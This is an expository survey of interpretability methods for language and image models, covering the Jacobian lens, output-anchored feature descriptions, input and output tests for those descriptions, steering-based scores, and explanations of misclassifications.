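### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It improves on an older tool, the logit lens, which applies the last normalisation and the output matrix directly to an activation h from the middle of the network:

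logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. VocabProj is nearly the same operation, applied to a feature's vector instead of a whole activation. Both methods assume that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the network as at the end. This holds fairly well in the last few layers but poorly in earlier ones, because the layers in between can turn the direction that stands for a concept into a quite different one.

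The J-lens replaces the assumption with an estimate of what the later layers do. Take the activation h(s) at position s in a text and change it by a small vector δ. The change passes through the later layers and alters the final residual stream at position s. Through attention, which moves information between positions, it can also alter the final residual stream at every later position u. If δ is small enough, the effect is close to linear:

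change in h_final(u) ≈ [∂h_final(u)/∂h(s)] δ

The expression in square brackets is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j says how much the i-th number of the final vector changes for each unit of change in the j-th number of h(s). Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over the starting position s, the positions u from s onwards, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, which gives one matrix per layer:

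J = average of ∂h_final(u)/∂h(s) over prompts, s and u ≥ s

The readout then uses J to carry the activation to the end of the network before applying the usual last steps:

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

Setting J to the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, gives back the logit lens.

To explain a feature, a researcher puts its vector v in place of h. Each row of the matrix W_U J is the J-lens vector for one token, a direction in the middle layer that makes the model more likely to say that token. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compares a direction with these vectors in two ways. The first ranks all tokens by the inner product of v with their J-lens vectors. The second approximates v as a sum of a few J-lens vectors with positive weights, which tends to give a less repetitive list because "limit", "Limit" and "limits" don't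 all need to appear.

Computing J requires a backward pass per prompt for each dimension of the residual stream, usually several thousand in all. After that, reading any activation or feature at that layer takes little more than a matrix multiplication. Gurnee and colleagues found that 10 prompts were enough to beat the logit lens in their tests, and that more prompts brought modest gains. According to *J-Space* (2026), an introduction to the method, Neuronpedia has published J matrices for dozens of open models.

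The published J-lens code sums the effects on later positions instead of averaging them, as does the formula in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026). With prompts of equal length, this only multiplies J by a constant, which the normalisation removes. However, *REVEAL* (2026) points out that the normalisation's effect depends on the context, so averaging the Jacobians and then normalising is not the same as averaging the changes in the tokens' logits. The J-lens ranking is therefore an approximation even for very small changes.

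TokenChange and the J-lens both average a feature's effect over contexts and include the later layers. TokenChange measures the effect of one large change to one feature on 32 prompts. The J-lens uses the slope at the model's normal activations, and the researcher can reuse that slope for every feature in the layer.

### Why the average matters

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the activation's general tendency to make the model say certain words with the particular use the model makes of it there. For a prompt p, write

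J(p) = J + E(p)

where E(p) is whatever is peculiar to that prompt. By definition, these peculiarities average to zero over the corpus.

Gurnee and colleagues' experiments with a Spanish passage give examples of such peculiarities. The model's representation of "Spanish" helps it answer "Spanish" when a question asks for the language, "Hola" when it asks for the word for hello, and "Peseta" when it asks for the currency before the euro. Each of the last two effects occurs only with a particular kind of question. Across a thousand unrelated texts, such effects are rare and point in different directions, so they shrink in the average, while a tendency to say "Spanish" in many contexts remains. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) describes the top tokens as showing what an activation "is disposed to say across contexts".

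A disposition of this kind may not make the model say the word immediately. In another experiment, the researchers added the J-lens vector for "lightning" to the activations on a message in which the user told the model that someone might have implanted a thought. The model named lightning when it reported the thought, but not earlier in its reply.

The following example is constructed and much smaller than any real model. The residual stream has two dimensions and the vocabulary has three tokens, whose rows in W_U are

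"the" = (1, 0), "spider" = (0, 1), "eight" = (−1, 0)

A feature in an early layer has the vector v = (1, 0). The corpus has only two prompts. Prompt A asks how many legs an animal has, and prompt B breaks off where an article should come next. Their Jacobians, written row by row, are

J(A) = [−3, 0; 2, 1] and J(B) = [3, 0; 2, 1]

so the average is J = [0, 0; 2, 1]. Multiplying v by each matrix and then by W_U gives these scores:

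| Matrix applied to v | Resulting vector | "the" | "spider" | "eight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (logit lens) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| J(A) only | (−3, 2) | −3 | 2 | 3 |
| J(B) only | (3, 2) | 3 | 2 | −3 |
| The average J (J-lens) | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The logit lens gives "the", because v happens to point in the direction that means "the" at the end of the network. Prompt A alone gives "eight" and prompt B alone gives "the". Only the average over the two prompts puts "spider" first, because raising the score of "spider" is the effect they share. Normalising (0, 2) to a root-mean-square size of 1 gives (0, 1.41), and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities of 67% for "spider" and 16% for each of the others.

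Averaging also loses information about individual contexts. In prompt A, the feature's largest effect is to promote "eight", but this effect doesn't appear in the J-lens readout. A feature that promotes a word in half of all contexts and suppresses it equally in the other half would appear to have no effect on that word.

In real models, the J-lens recovers concepts at depths where the logit lens fails. *J-Space* compares the two on Gemma-3 4B, which has 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers shown, the logit lens gives tentative continuations such as "been", "not" and "a", and "spider" appears only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first in layers 22 to 24, after which "legs" and "claws" replace it at the top.

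Gurnee and colleagues tested this more systematically on six kinds of prompt where the model has to work out a known concept that is neither in the text nor the next word. The J-lens ranked the concept higher than the logit lens did on all six, though only modestly on two. They also compared the J-lens with the tuned lens, which trains a linear map at each layer to predict the model's final output. The tuned lens did worst, because it tended to show the final answer too early. For example, when the model had to identify Mars before answering "red", the tuned lens showed "red" in place of "Mars".

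*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* derives conditions under which the average Jacobian matches the best linear readout of the model's upcoming output. For instance, activations would have to follow a Gaussian distribution, and the later layers would have to be close to linear. Under those conditions, the J-lens and a trained predictor should give similar results. The J-lens and the tuned lens give different results, so departures from those conditions probably matter, although the tuned lens also differs in predicting only the next token.

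### Where these methods fail

J-lens readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the activations there contain nothing the model could put into words, or contain something that an average over so many later layers fails to pick up. Since VocabProj is also weakest in early layers, an unintelligible list of tokens is poor evidence that an early feature has no meaning.

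A list of tokens can only express what the vocabulary allows. "Photosynthesis", for example, is not a single token in Claude's vocabulary, so the J-lens can at best return the fragment "phot". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) is one attempt to overcome this limit. Gurnee and colleagues propose another, the template lens, which finds a direction for each of about 12,700 common words. A language model writes passages that the word would naturally continue, and the direction comes from comparing the average activation at the end of those passages with the average for other words. The template lens found multi-token concepts about as often as single-token ones, whereas the J-lens did much worse on multi-token concepts. But someone still has to choose the words in advance, and, like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes skips ahead to the model's answer. Natural language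 autoencoders write whole sentences, but they require more computation and have a greater risk of inventing content.

Some features have no verbal content. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of features that track a token's position in the text. To see how common such features are, Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to the decoder columns of a large SAE and measured how sharply each feature's scores peaked on a few tokens. A feature for numerical limits had one of the sharpest peaks, and its top tokens were forms of "limit" in several languages. It was active on phrases such as "strictly positive", where the model was not about to say "limit". Most features had no such peak, including one for the loop variable in a countdown loop and one for the first digit of a page range in a citation. The top tokens for these two features were unrelated to either role. Excluding features that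 trigger the next word, at most about 15% of the dictionary passed the researchers' threshold at any layer. An explainer model would still write a fluent description of the top tokens for the rest, so it makes sense to check for a peak before asking for a description.

A word can also appear in the J-lens without playing any part in the task. "Spanish" appeared about equally often whether the model had to name the language of a Spanish passage, answer questions that depended on the language, or just continue the text. The researchers then swapped the J-lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model now named French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Because the J-lens describes average causal effects, researchers have to intervene on a particular prompt to find out whether the model is using a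 concept there.

Interventions again require choosing a strength. One feature can have different effects at different strengths, as the "AI self-disclaimer" feature in Qwen showed. Some features also barely affect the output at a value of m where others ruin it. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues generate text to test their descriptions, they therefore raise or lower the feature until the model's next-token probabilities have moved by a set amount. They measure this change by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

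At a divergence of 0.5, a feature for buying and downloading products made the model write about purchasing property. At 1, the model wrote "purchase" over and over. Pushing the same feature equally far in the negative direction produced long runs of zeros and stray punctuation. The word "purchase" still fits the feature, but the zeros have nothing to do with shopping. Strong steering puts the model in states that ordinary text never produces, so some of the output reflects disruption of the model rather than what the feature represents. The J-lens avoids this problem by using very small changes around normal activations, but its results are not guaranteed to hold for the large changes used in steering.

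### Reviving dead features

Because output-anchored methods need only a feature's vector, Gur-Arieh and colleagues could use them to describe "dead" features, which made up as much as 29% of the features in some Gemma-2 SAEs. They sampled 1,850 features of Gemma-2 2B that were dead in Neuronpedia's data, some from SAEs trained on the residual stream and others from SAEs trained on the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time.

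For each feature, a language model wrote 150 sentences that should activate it according to its VocabProj and TokenChange descriptions. The researchers also made 1,450 sequences of 1 to 32 tokens by randomly combining the tokens the two methods listed. They counted a feature as revived if any of these 1,600 prompts activated it.

This worked for 62% of the residual-stream features (491) and 9.1% of the MLP features (85). One revived feature had top tokens about games and players, and VocabProj described it as relating to gaming, players and game mechanics. A sentence about "Player Agency" and branching narratives activated it. When the researchers amplified it on neutral openings such as "I think", the model generated text about game tutorials and game balance. The input and output evidence agree for this feature, which nobody could have found with the original corpus.

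The experiment shows that many "dead" features are inactive only on a particular corpus, as Paulo and colleagues also found when they changed theirs. It is much weaker evidence that the descriptions are right about what activates these features. Of the revived features, 73% responded to a sequence of two tokens, the marker for the start of a text and one token from the list. Only 12% responded to one of the sentences, which are a better test of the description's meaning. Two tokens at the start of a text are an unusual input, and a residual-stream feature may be active on a token only because the token's vector resembles the feature's. With 1,600 attempts per feature, some successes could also be luck. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report no control for this, such as trying each feature on prompts made from another feature's tokens. The results don't show whether the nine in ten MLP features that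 stayed inactive had wrong descriptions, were tested on prompts that were too simple, or really are dead.

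## Testing the two kinds of explanation and combining them

An explainer model can write a fluent description of almost anything, including a list of unrelated tokens, so researchers have to test its descriptions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use two tests. The input test measures how well a description predicts which texts activate the feature. The output test measures how well the description predicts what the model being explained writes when researchers steer the feature. Both tests need only the description, so researchers can apply them to either kind of explanation.

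### The input test and the output test

The input test has three steps:

1. Give the description to a language model and ask for five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not.
2. Run the ten sentences through the model that contains the feature, and record the feature's highest activation in each sentence.
3. Compare the means of the two groups. The description passes if the first mean is higher than the second.

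The researchers take the highest activation because a feature may respond strongly to one word in a sentence and to nothing else.

The output test compares the feature with two others:

1. Pick two other features at random.
2. Steer each of the three features in turn while the model continues the openings "I think", "We" and "The explanation is simple:". Using four strengths, two positive and two negative, gives 12 short texts per feature.
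3. Show a judge, which is another language model, the description and the three sets of texts, and ask which set fits. The description passes if the judge picks the right set.

A judge that guesses at random is right one time in three. The steering strengths correspond to KL divergences of 0.25 and 0.5, which keeps the three features comparable.

Suppose a feature is active on expressions of thanks near the end of a letter and promotes closing phrases such as "Kind regards". An explainer given the activating texts describes the feature as "expressions of thanks". Five sentences written from this description, such as "Thank you for your help", produce activations of 6, 4, 0, 5 and 3, with a mean of 3.6. Five sentences about rocks and trains all produce activations of 0, so the description passes the input test.

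For the output test, the researchers amplify the feature, and the model writes "I think that is all for now. Best wishes". Amplifying two random features makes it write about football in one case and about a charity that is grateful to its donors in the other. A judge looking for expressions of thanks picks the charity text, so the same description fails this test.

An explainer given only the promoted words would describe the feature as "closing phrases of letters". With this description, the judge picks the right set. But sentences such as "Kind regards, Anna" don't activate the feature, because it fires before the closing phrase, not on it. Both means are zero, so the description fails the input test.

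### What a pass can hide

Both tests give only a pass or a fail, so a narrow pass counts as much as a clear one. On the input test, if a feature is inactive on the unrelated sentences, activating on just one of the other five is enough to make their mean higher. The unrelated sentences are also an easy comparison, because the prompt asks for ones that have nothing to do with the description. For the feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but it would pass if one of its five sentences contained "don't stop". The description "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, and it would pass as well.

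Oikarinen and colleagues examined this weakness across 18 ways of scoring input-anchored explanations. In one example, a neuron is active only on pets, and six pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A good score should be highest for "pet" and lower for both "dog", which is too narrow, and "animal", which is too broad. Intersection over union is one score that works. It divides the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the neuron by the number that do either or both. It gives 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

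The researchers turned this into two general checks. They corrupted the labels marking which inputs fit a description, either deleting half of the correct ones or adding extra ones, and checked whether each score fell. Only five scores passed both checks, including intersection over union and the ordinary correlation coefficient. The difference between mean activations, which is close to what the input test uses, did not pass both. The input test is therefore better at catching wrong descriptions than at choosing between two that are roughly right.

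The output test is lenient in a different way. The judge only has to distinguish the feature from two random ones, so "politics" might well pass as a description of a feature that promotes words about elections. A pass also doesn't establish the direction of the effect, because the judge sees texts from both directions of steering. For a feature described as urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions, the amplified texts mention an epidemic, a public health emergency and an invasion of worms in a barn. The texts from negative steering are about films and software, among other things, and are little help to the judge. If the feature suppressed talk of epidemics instead, the epidemics would appear under negative steering, and the judge could still match the set to the description.

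Gur-Arieh and colleagues call their output test "fairly noisy" and compensate by using several prompts and thousands of features. Its averages are therefore more trustworthy than its result for any one feature. Two checks support those averages. When the researchers steered 800 features more strongly, the texts became more garbled but the results were similar. Three graduate students also did the judge model's task for 100 features, and the model did better.

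### How the two kinds of explanation score

The researchers tested about 12,000 features from four models: Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B, the instruction-tuned version of that Llama model, and GPT-2 small. The features came from SAEs, except in the instruction-tuned model, where they were neurons. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed the input test, then the percentage that passed the output test. The last two columns show results for combinations of all three methods.

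| Features | Activating examples | VocabProj | TokenChange | One description from all the evidence | Three descriptions joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, residual stream | 57 / 49 | 50 / 57 | 45 / 55 | 67 / 65 | 58 / 67 |
| Gemma-2 2B, MLP | 50 / 35 | 21 / 37 | 22 / 40 | 56 / 49 | 32 / 50 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, residual stream | 30 / 72 | 18 / 64 | 21 / 72 | 36 / 71 | 29 / 75 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, MLP | 56 / 50 | 20 / 48 | 25 / 53 | 63 / 52 | 39 / 56 |
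| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 44 / 44 | 24 / 43 | 25 / 43 | 60 / 47 | 42 / 47 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP | 40 / 34 | 6 / 38 | 6 / 37 | 50 / 37 | 24 / 37 |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 86 / 37 | 71 / 46 | 74 / 44 | 86 / 42 | 85 / 45 |

On the input test, descriptions from activating examples beat both output methods in every row of the results, by 7 to 33 points over the better of the two. On the output test, the better output method leads by at most 9 points, and it is level with activating examples for the residual-stream features of Llama and GPT-2. Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that each kind of explanation does better on its own test, often by as much as 15 to 30 points, but margins that large appear only on the input test.

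Some scores are also low in absolute terms. Given a description based on activating examples, the judge picked the right texts for 35% of Gemma's MLP features and 34% of GPT-2's, hardly better than guessing. Someone using such a description to choose one of these features for steering would have learned almost nothing about what it does. The output methods added only a few points. The researchers suggest that MLP layers change the residual stream gradually, which would make their features harder to steer.

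A useless description is more likely to pass the input test by luck for a neuron than for an SAE feature. An SAE feature is usually at zero, so a useless description will tend to produce two mean activations of zero and fail. A neuron has some activation on almost any text, so a useless description should pass about half the time. VocabProj's 71% on neurons is therefore less impressive than it looks next to its 50% on Gemma's residual-stream features.

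Gur-Arieh and colleagues also suggest the output methods as a substitute for a corpus search, which takes more compute. In Gemma's residual stream, descriptions written from the VocabProj and TokenChange tokens together passed the input test 53% of the time, only 3.5 points less than descriptions written from activating examples. But the gap was 26 points for Gemma's MLP features and more than 30 for those of Llama and GPT-2, so a list of promoted words is a poor guide to what activates the MLP features in these models.

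The results were similar when six graduate students rated descriptions of 100 Gemma features. They preferred descriptions based on activating examples for the input side, VocabProj for the output side, and all three methods combined for both. The comparison slightly favors activating examples because the students judged the input side against the same data the explainer had used to write those descriptions.

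### Combining the evidence

Gur-Arieh and colleagues build these combinations, which they call ensembles, in two ways. In the first, the explainer receives the raw evidence in a single prompt, which contains the five texts that activate the feature most strongly and the lists of tokens from VocabProj and TokenChange. The explainer is told to write one or two sentences on what triggers the feature and what it does once triggered. A sample answer in the prompt describes a neuron that detects verbs ending in "ing" and then promotes words about direction or movement. In the second, the researchers write a description with each method and join the three. They also tried having a language model summarise the three descriptions, but this did worse.

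The first kind of ensemble was better on the input test. It beat every individual method in all seven rows, except on neurons, where a more elaborate input method did better. It also beat descriptions from activating examples on the output test in every row but one, where they tied. The second kind was usually the best on the output test, but it did much worse on the input test for MLP features. In Gemma, 50% of the descriptions from activating examples passed the input test, and joining the two output descriptions to them reduced this to 32%. This is probably because the model writing the test sentences couldn't tell which part of the description was about inputs, and wrote some sentences about the feature's effects. A person reading such a label could also confuse the two.

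More surprisingly, adding output evidence improved the input scores. For GPT-2's MLP features, descriptions based on VocabProj alone passed the input test 6% of the time and those based on activating examples alone passed 40% of the time, but descriptions based on both passed 51% of the time. Five texts can share several patterns, and the promoted words may help the explainer choose the right one. Length could also contribute because, as the researchers point out, a longer description gives the sentence writer more chances to include at least one word that activates the feature.

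Descriptions that do better on the input test don't necessarily do better on the output test. The researchers also tested descriptions of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct's neurons that Choi and colleagues had selected from many candidates. These passed the input test 90% of the time, the highest rate in the study, but passed the output test only 39% of the time, compared with 46% for VocabProj.

More recent tools let the explainer collect both kinds of evidence itself. For example, the agent in *automating interpretability with agents 2* can look up the tokens a feature promotes and can also steer the feature. A hybrid method for vision models gives the explainer both activating images and the results of steering.

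### Input scores and output scores

It is also possible to measure which side of a feature matters more without writing a description. Arad and colleagues start from the list L of the 20 tokens that vocabulary projection ranks highest for a feature. They then collect 20 to 100 texts that activate the feature strongly and take the most active token from each, which gives a set T. The input score is the share of these tokens that are also in L:

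input score = (number of tokens in T that are also in L) / (number of tokens in T)

The name "input score" is slightly misleading, because a feature with a clear input pattern can score zero if it promotes different words from those that activate it. The feature that is active on "election" and promotes "year" would probably score zero. A high input score means that the feature's vector still resembles the token it responds to.

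The output score comes from an intervention. The researchers run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and amplify the feature by ten times the largest feature activation on that prompt. They find the token in L that now ranks highest among the model's predictions, and combine its rank r with its probability p:

P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the difference that steering makes:

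output score = P(steered) − P(normal)

In a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, even a token ranked 100th has a rank factor of 0.9996, so in practice the score is close to the probability of the most likely token on the list. Computing the score takes one run per feature, because P(normal) is near zero on a neutral prompt.

The feature for "primary", which made the model write "school" over and over, has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. A feature from a later layer has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. The tokens it promotes are forms of "hair", and at a suitable strength it makes the model continue "She saw" by describing a girl with messy hair in a crowd.

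These two are typical of the early and late layers of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. Features in the middle layers score low on both. They may do intermediate work that isn't apparent from the current word or the next one, but the scores can't show what that work is.

Features with high output scores work better for steering because amplifying them directly raises the probability of the words on their list. Amplifying an input feature makes the model behave as if a certain word had just appeared. Arad and colleagues steered each feature on 50 openings and counted how many tokens from its list L appeared in each continuation of up to 20 tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 across all features and 1.1 to 1.4 among those with output scores of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random didn't change the average. In the later layers alone, keeping only the high-scoring features raised the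 average from about 0.8 to between 1.1 and 1.4, so depth alone doesn't explain the result.

This experiment is partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of tokens. AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is a more independent test. A language model judges whether the steered text contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the user's instruction, and the benchmark combines the three ratings into a score from 0 to 2. For an instruction-tuned Gemma-2 9B, the original AxBench study reported scores of 0.19 and 0.14 for SAE steering at two layers. After removing features with output scores below 0.1, Arad and colleagues obtained 0.55 and 0.47.

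They describe this as an improvement of two to three times, but not all of it comes from the selection. In their own repetition of the experiment, SAE steering scored 0.29 and 0.39 before they removed any features. From there, the scores rose by 86% at one layer and 21% at the other. The filtered averages also leave out the concepts whose features were removed, while the scores for competing methods cover all the concepts. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.07. So the output score helps people choose among SAE features, but steering with even the best of them scored well below prompting.

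A few features score high on both measures, and these are less useful for steering than their output scores suggest. One promotes forms of "contact", with "lenses" further down its list of promoted tokens. Steering it made the model write about "the lenses of the lenses", so the feature produced a word that usually follows "contact" instead of the concept itself. A feature for "mission" produced "statement", and one for "have" produced "been". Arad and colleagues measured how often two words occur together compared with chance, and found that features with high input scores tended to produce words that commonly accompany the top token on their list, whatever their output scores. Features with high output scores and low input scores are therefore better choices for steering. This evidence comes from the residual streams of two Gemma-2 models, and the researchers didn't test MLP features or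 combinations of several features.

### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues score output-anchored explanations on a continuous scale. For a description z, they have the model write one text while they steer the feature and another without steering. A second language model, the scorer, then estimates how probable the description is after reading each text:

score = average of [log p(z | steered text) − log p(z | normal text)]

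If the description's log probability is −12 after the normal text and −9 after the steered text, the score is 3, meaning the description is about 20 times more probable after the steered text. A score near zero means the description has little to do with the change.

Very strong steering can produce a high score trivially, because anyone can describe the effect if the model writes "purchase" over and over. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare scores only at a fixed strength, again measured by KL divergence. As a control, they gave features the descriptions of other features, and these scored lower than the real ones. Their method compares steered text with normal text, so a description that fits the general side effects of steering, such as repetitive writing, could score well. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test, the two random features used for comparison share those side effects.

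Paulo and colleagues' input-based scores also use a language model as the scorer. In detection, the scorer reads a text and decides from the description whether the feature is active in it. In fuzzing, some words in the text are marked, and the scorer decides whether those are the words on which the feature is active. At one late layer of Gemma 2 9B, the researchers compared the fuzzing scores of input-anchored explanations with the intervention scores of output-anchored explanations for the same features. The correlation was slightly negative, so features that were hard to explain from their inputs were, on average, a little easier to explain from their effects.

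One feature makes the model write words associated with reputation. The texts that activate it share no simple pattern except that such a word is likely to come next, and its input-anchored explanation scored only 0.6 on detection, where guessing scores 0.5. The feature's effect can be described in one word, but describing what the texts have in common would require describing much of the computation the model uses to predict that reputation is about to come up.

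The correlation is weak and comes from a layer about three quarters of the way through the model, in the region where Arad and colleagues found mostly output features. It also compares two descriptions of each feature, so it doesn't show that a description that scores well on inputs will score badly on outputs. It does show that a low input-based score is a poor reason to discard a feature, at least in late layers.

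### When the two descriptions disagree

Disagreement between an input-anchored and an output-anchored explanation can mean that one of them is wrong, or that the feature has two different sides. The 100 Gemma features that Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared by hand include examples of both:

| Relation | Share | From activating examples | From promoted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Genres of storytelling, particularly horror, drama and fantasy | Dramatic, horror and suspenseful stories |
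| Composition | 23% | Political events and milestones | Days, weeks, weekends and months |
| Abstraction | 23% | Bird species and wildlife | Birdwatching and ornithology |
| Different | 13% | Notable locations, organizations or events | Self-reflection, purpose and generalization |

The "election year" feature is the example of composition, where the input and output descriptions are both correct but incomplete. A reader can often recognise such a feature by putting a word that activates it before a word it promotes and checking whether they form a familiar phrase, such as "inauguration day".

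The abstraction example is borderline. Birdwatching is hardly more general than birds and wildlife, so another judge could have called the descriptions similar. When the output description is clearly broader, the input description may be too narrow because the explainer saw only a few examples. A researcher can check this by writing sentences that fit the broader concept but not the narrower one. If these sentences activate the feature, the input description needs to be broader. If they don't, the feature affects a broader concept than the one that activates it.

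Both descriptions in the last row are probably bad. "Notable locations, organizations or events" would fit a large share of news articles. On the output side, TokenChange's description was about the word "general", so the feature may promote that word, and the explainer for VocabProj may have turned it into a theme from philosophy. Rechecking the raw tokens and activating texts would be more useful than looking for a link between places and self-reflection.

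Even this vague pair passed both tests, which is further evidence that the tests are lenient. The 41% may also overstate how often the two sides agree in general, because the comparison left out descriptions that failed, and a description of just one side will often fail the test for the other.

Applying both tests to both descriptions helps show why the descriptions disagree. If each passes its own test and fails the other, as in the constructed example with letters, the feature probably responds to one thing and promotes another, and its label should mention both. If a description fails its own test, the disagreement is weak evidence about the feature until someone writes a better description. If several new attempts also fail, the feature may have no coherent meaning on the side being described, whether input or output. A single failure could come from a poor description or a poor feature,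 a problem that Paulo and Belrose (2026) raise about description-based scores in general in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*. The output test is noisy, so it is also worth repeating with new random features before drawing a conclusion.

### Labelling features by type

A label is easier to use if its wording shows whether it describes the feature's inputs or its outputs. "Expressions of thanks" could mean that the feature detects thanks or that it makes the model express them, whereas "active on thanks; promotes letter closings" is clear.

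Combining the two kinds of explanation matters most in attribution graphs, which show how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the model's answer. Suppose the prompt asks for the currency of the country whose capital is Tokyo. An early feature might be labeled "Tokyo" because it is active on that word, and a late one "say 'yen'" because it promotes that answer. People who draw these graphs often use "say" to mark output features. Between the two there might be a feature for Japan. The word "Japan" is not in the prompt and the model isn't about to write it, so neither the current token nor the next one would identify the feature. Its label has to come from the range of texts that activate it and from its influence on later features, such as "say 'yen'".

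A feature's layer gives an unreliable first guess about which type of label it needs. Arad and colleagues' feature for "have" is in layer 3 of Gemma-2 2B, where most features only reflect the input, yet amplifying it made the model write "been". A "say" label means that the feature causes the model to write a word, so it needs evidence from steering, or at least from vocabulary projection, and not just from texts in which the word came next.

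## When the model misclassifies what it sees

Suppose a researcher shows an image classifier 100 photographs of wolves and 100 of huskies. It calls 90 of the wolves and 30 of the huskies "wolf", and the rest "husky". One feature inside the classifier is active on exactly the 120 images that it calls "wolf":

| | Feature active, answer "wolf" | Feature inactive, answer "husky" |
|---|---|---|
| Wolves | 90 | 10 |
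| Huskies | 30 | 70 |

A researcher who labels the feature by what the images show would call it "a wolf", which is true of 90 of the 120 images, or 75%. Labeling it by the classifier's answers would give "what the model calls a wolf", which is true of all 120. This second label also has the higher intersection over union, at 1 compared with 90/130, or 0.69, for "a wolf".

### What the strongest examples leave out

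An explainer that sees only the five strongest examples may never find out about the huskies. Even if the feature is just as strong on huskies as on wolves, the chance that all five images show real wolves is

(90/120) × (89/119) × (88/118) × (87/117) × (86/116) ≈ 0.23

The chance is probably higher in practice, because a typical wolf is likely to activate the feature more strongly than a husky that resembles one. If the activations run from 5 to 10 on the wolves and from 1 to 4 on the huskies, the 90 strongest examples are all wolves. The explainer then writes "a wolf" because it has seen only wolves.

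Sampling images from the whole range of activations largely solves this problem. Twenty images drawn at random from the 120 would include five huskies on average, and the chance of drawing none is about 0.2%. The explainer also needs the true labels, since it could mistake the same huskies for wolves. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) similarly warn in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* that, when two models are compared, the same images can activate a concept from each most strongly even though the two concepts are unrelated on all other images.

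### What each label hides

If the feature is labelled "a wolf", a researcher might discard the 30 huskies as noise or take them as evidence of a second meaning, such as "wolves and some huskies". Some units do have several meanings. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) describes a neuron that writes towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet" and activates on pictures of boats and of cars. A feature that stood for both wolves and huskies would tend to raise the scores of both classes. If this feature raises only the "wolf" score, even on huskies, the model is more likely to have misread the 30 images as wolves.

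The label "what the model calls a wolf" reflects the model's errors but is nearly circular. If someone asks why the classifier called a husky a wolf, the answer is that a feature for things it calls wolves was active. The label does rule out a feature that tracks actual wolves, which would be active on all 100 wolves and no huskies. But many features could have the same label. One might detect a pattern in the fur, another might be the classifier's final "wolf" score, and a third might be a by-product of that score with no effect on anything.

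We can get a more informative description by comparing the 30 huskies that the classifier calls wolves with the 70 that it doesn't. All 100 are huskies, so the species can't explain the difference. Suppose 27 of the 30 have plain grey faces, without the white mask of a typical husky, and only 7 of the 70 do. "A plain grey face" is a candidate description that refers to the input and can be used to predict which new huskies the classifier will get wrong. But this is only an association, since the grey-faced huskies might also have been photographed in different places, and the background could be the cause.

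Kondapaneni and colleagues use the classifier's answers to select images, but not to describe the concepts. They collect every image that a model assigns to a class, rightly or wrongly, cut the images into patches, and split the model's activations on the patches into ten visual concepts. For the class "volleyball", they found a concept in ResNet-50 that responds to players in action, especially hands and arms near the net. They then tried to predict this concept from the neurons of a smaller network, ResNet-18, and looked at the six neurons that contributed most to the prediction.

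One of the six, neuron 465, responds to the edges between a volleyball net and the background, and to balls high in the air. Kondapaneni and colleagues write that it also seems to mistake some grid-like textures for nets. Their evidence is a set of activating images, which is equally consistent with the neuron detecting grids in general, including nets, and making no mistake. The model could still misclassify a picture of a fence if the neuron's activity raises the "volleyball" score through the later layers. To find out, a researcher would have to change the neuron's activation on pictures of fences and see whether that score changes.

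### Describing a prediction by its effect on the class score

*Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) introduces FaithTrace, which explains individual predictions from the output side. Let h be the classifier's activation vector for an image, and let S(h) be the score of the predicted class.

1. Language models propose 130 short phrases that might describe the class. GPT-3.5 writes 100 from the class name alone, and a model that also sees the image writes 30. The researchers drop phrases that merely repeat the class name.
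2. A linear map carries h into the space in which CLIP compares images with text.
3. For each phrase t, the method finds the direction in which a small change to h would most increase its similarity to the phrase. Scaled to length 1, this direction is v(t).
4. The method calculates how steeply the class score rises in that direction, influence(t) = ∇S(h) · v(t), and returns the phrases with the highest values.

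Removing repetitions of the class name prevents the crudest form of circularity, in which the explanation for "wolf" is "wolf".

The researchers tested the method on 100 misclassified images for each of five classifiers. Their first metric, the directional score, is influence(t). They report its mean and how often it is negative. A negative score would mean the phrase counts against the prediction. For the second metric, the influence curve, they move h by six distances, from 1% to 32% of its length. In insertion, they move h towards the phrase and record how much the classifier's confidence in its answer rises. In deletion, they move h the opposite way and record how much the confidence falls. Confidence runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the class's lead over its nearest rival.

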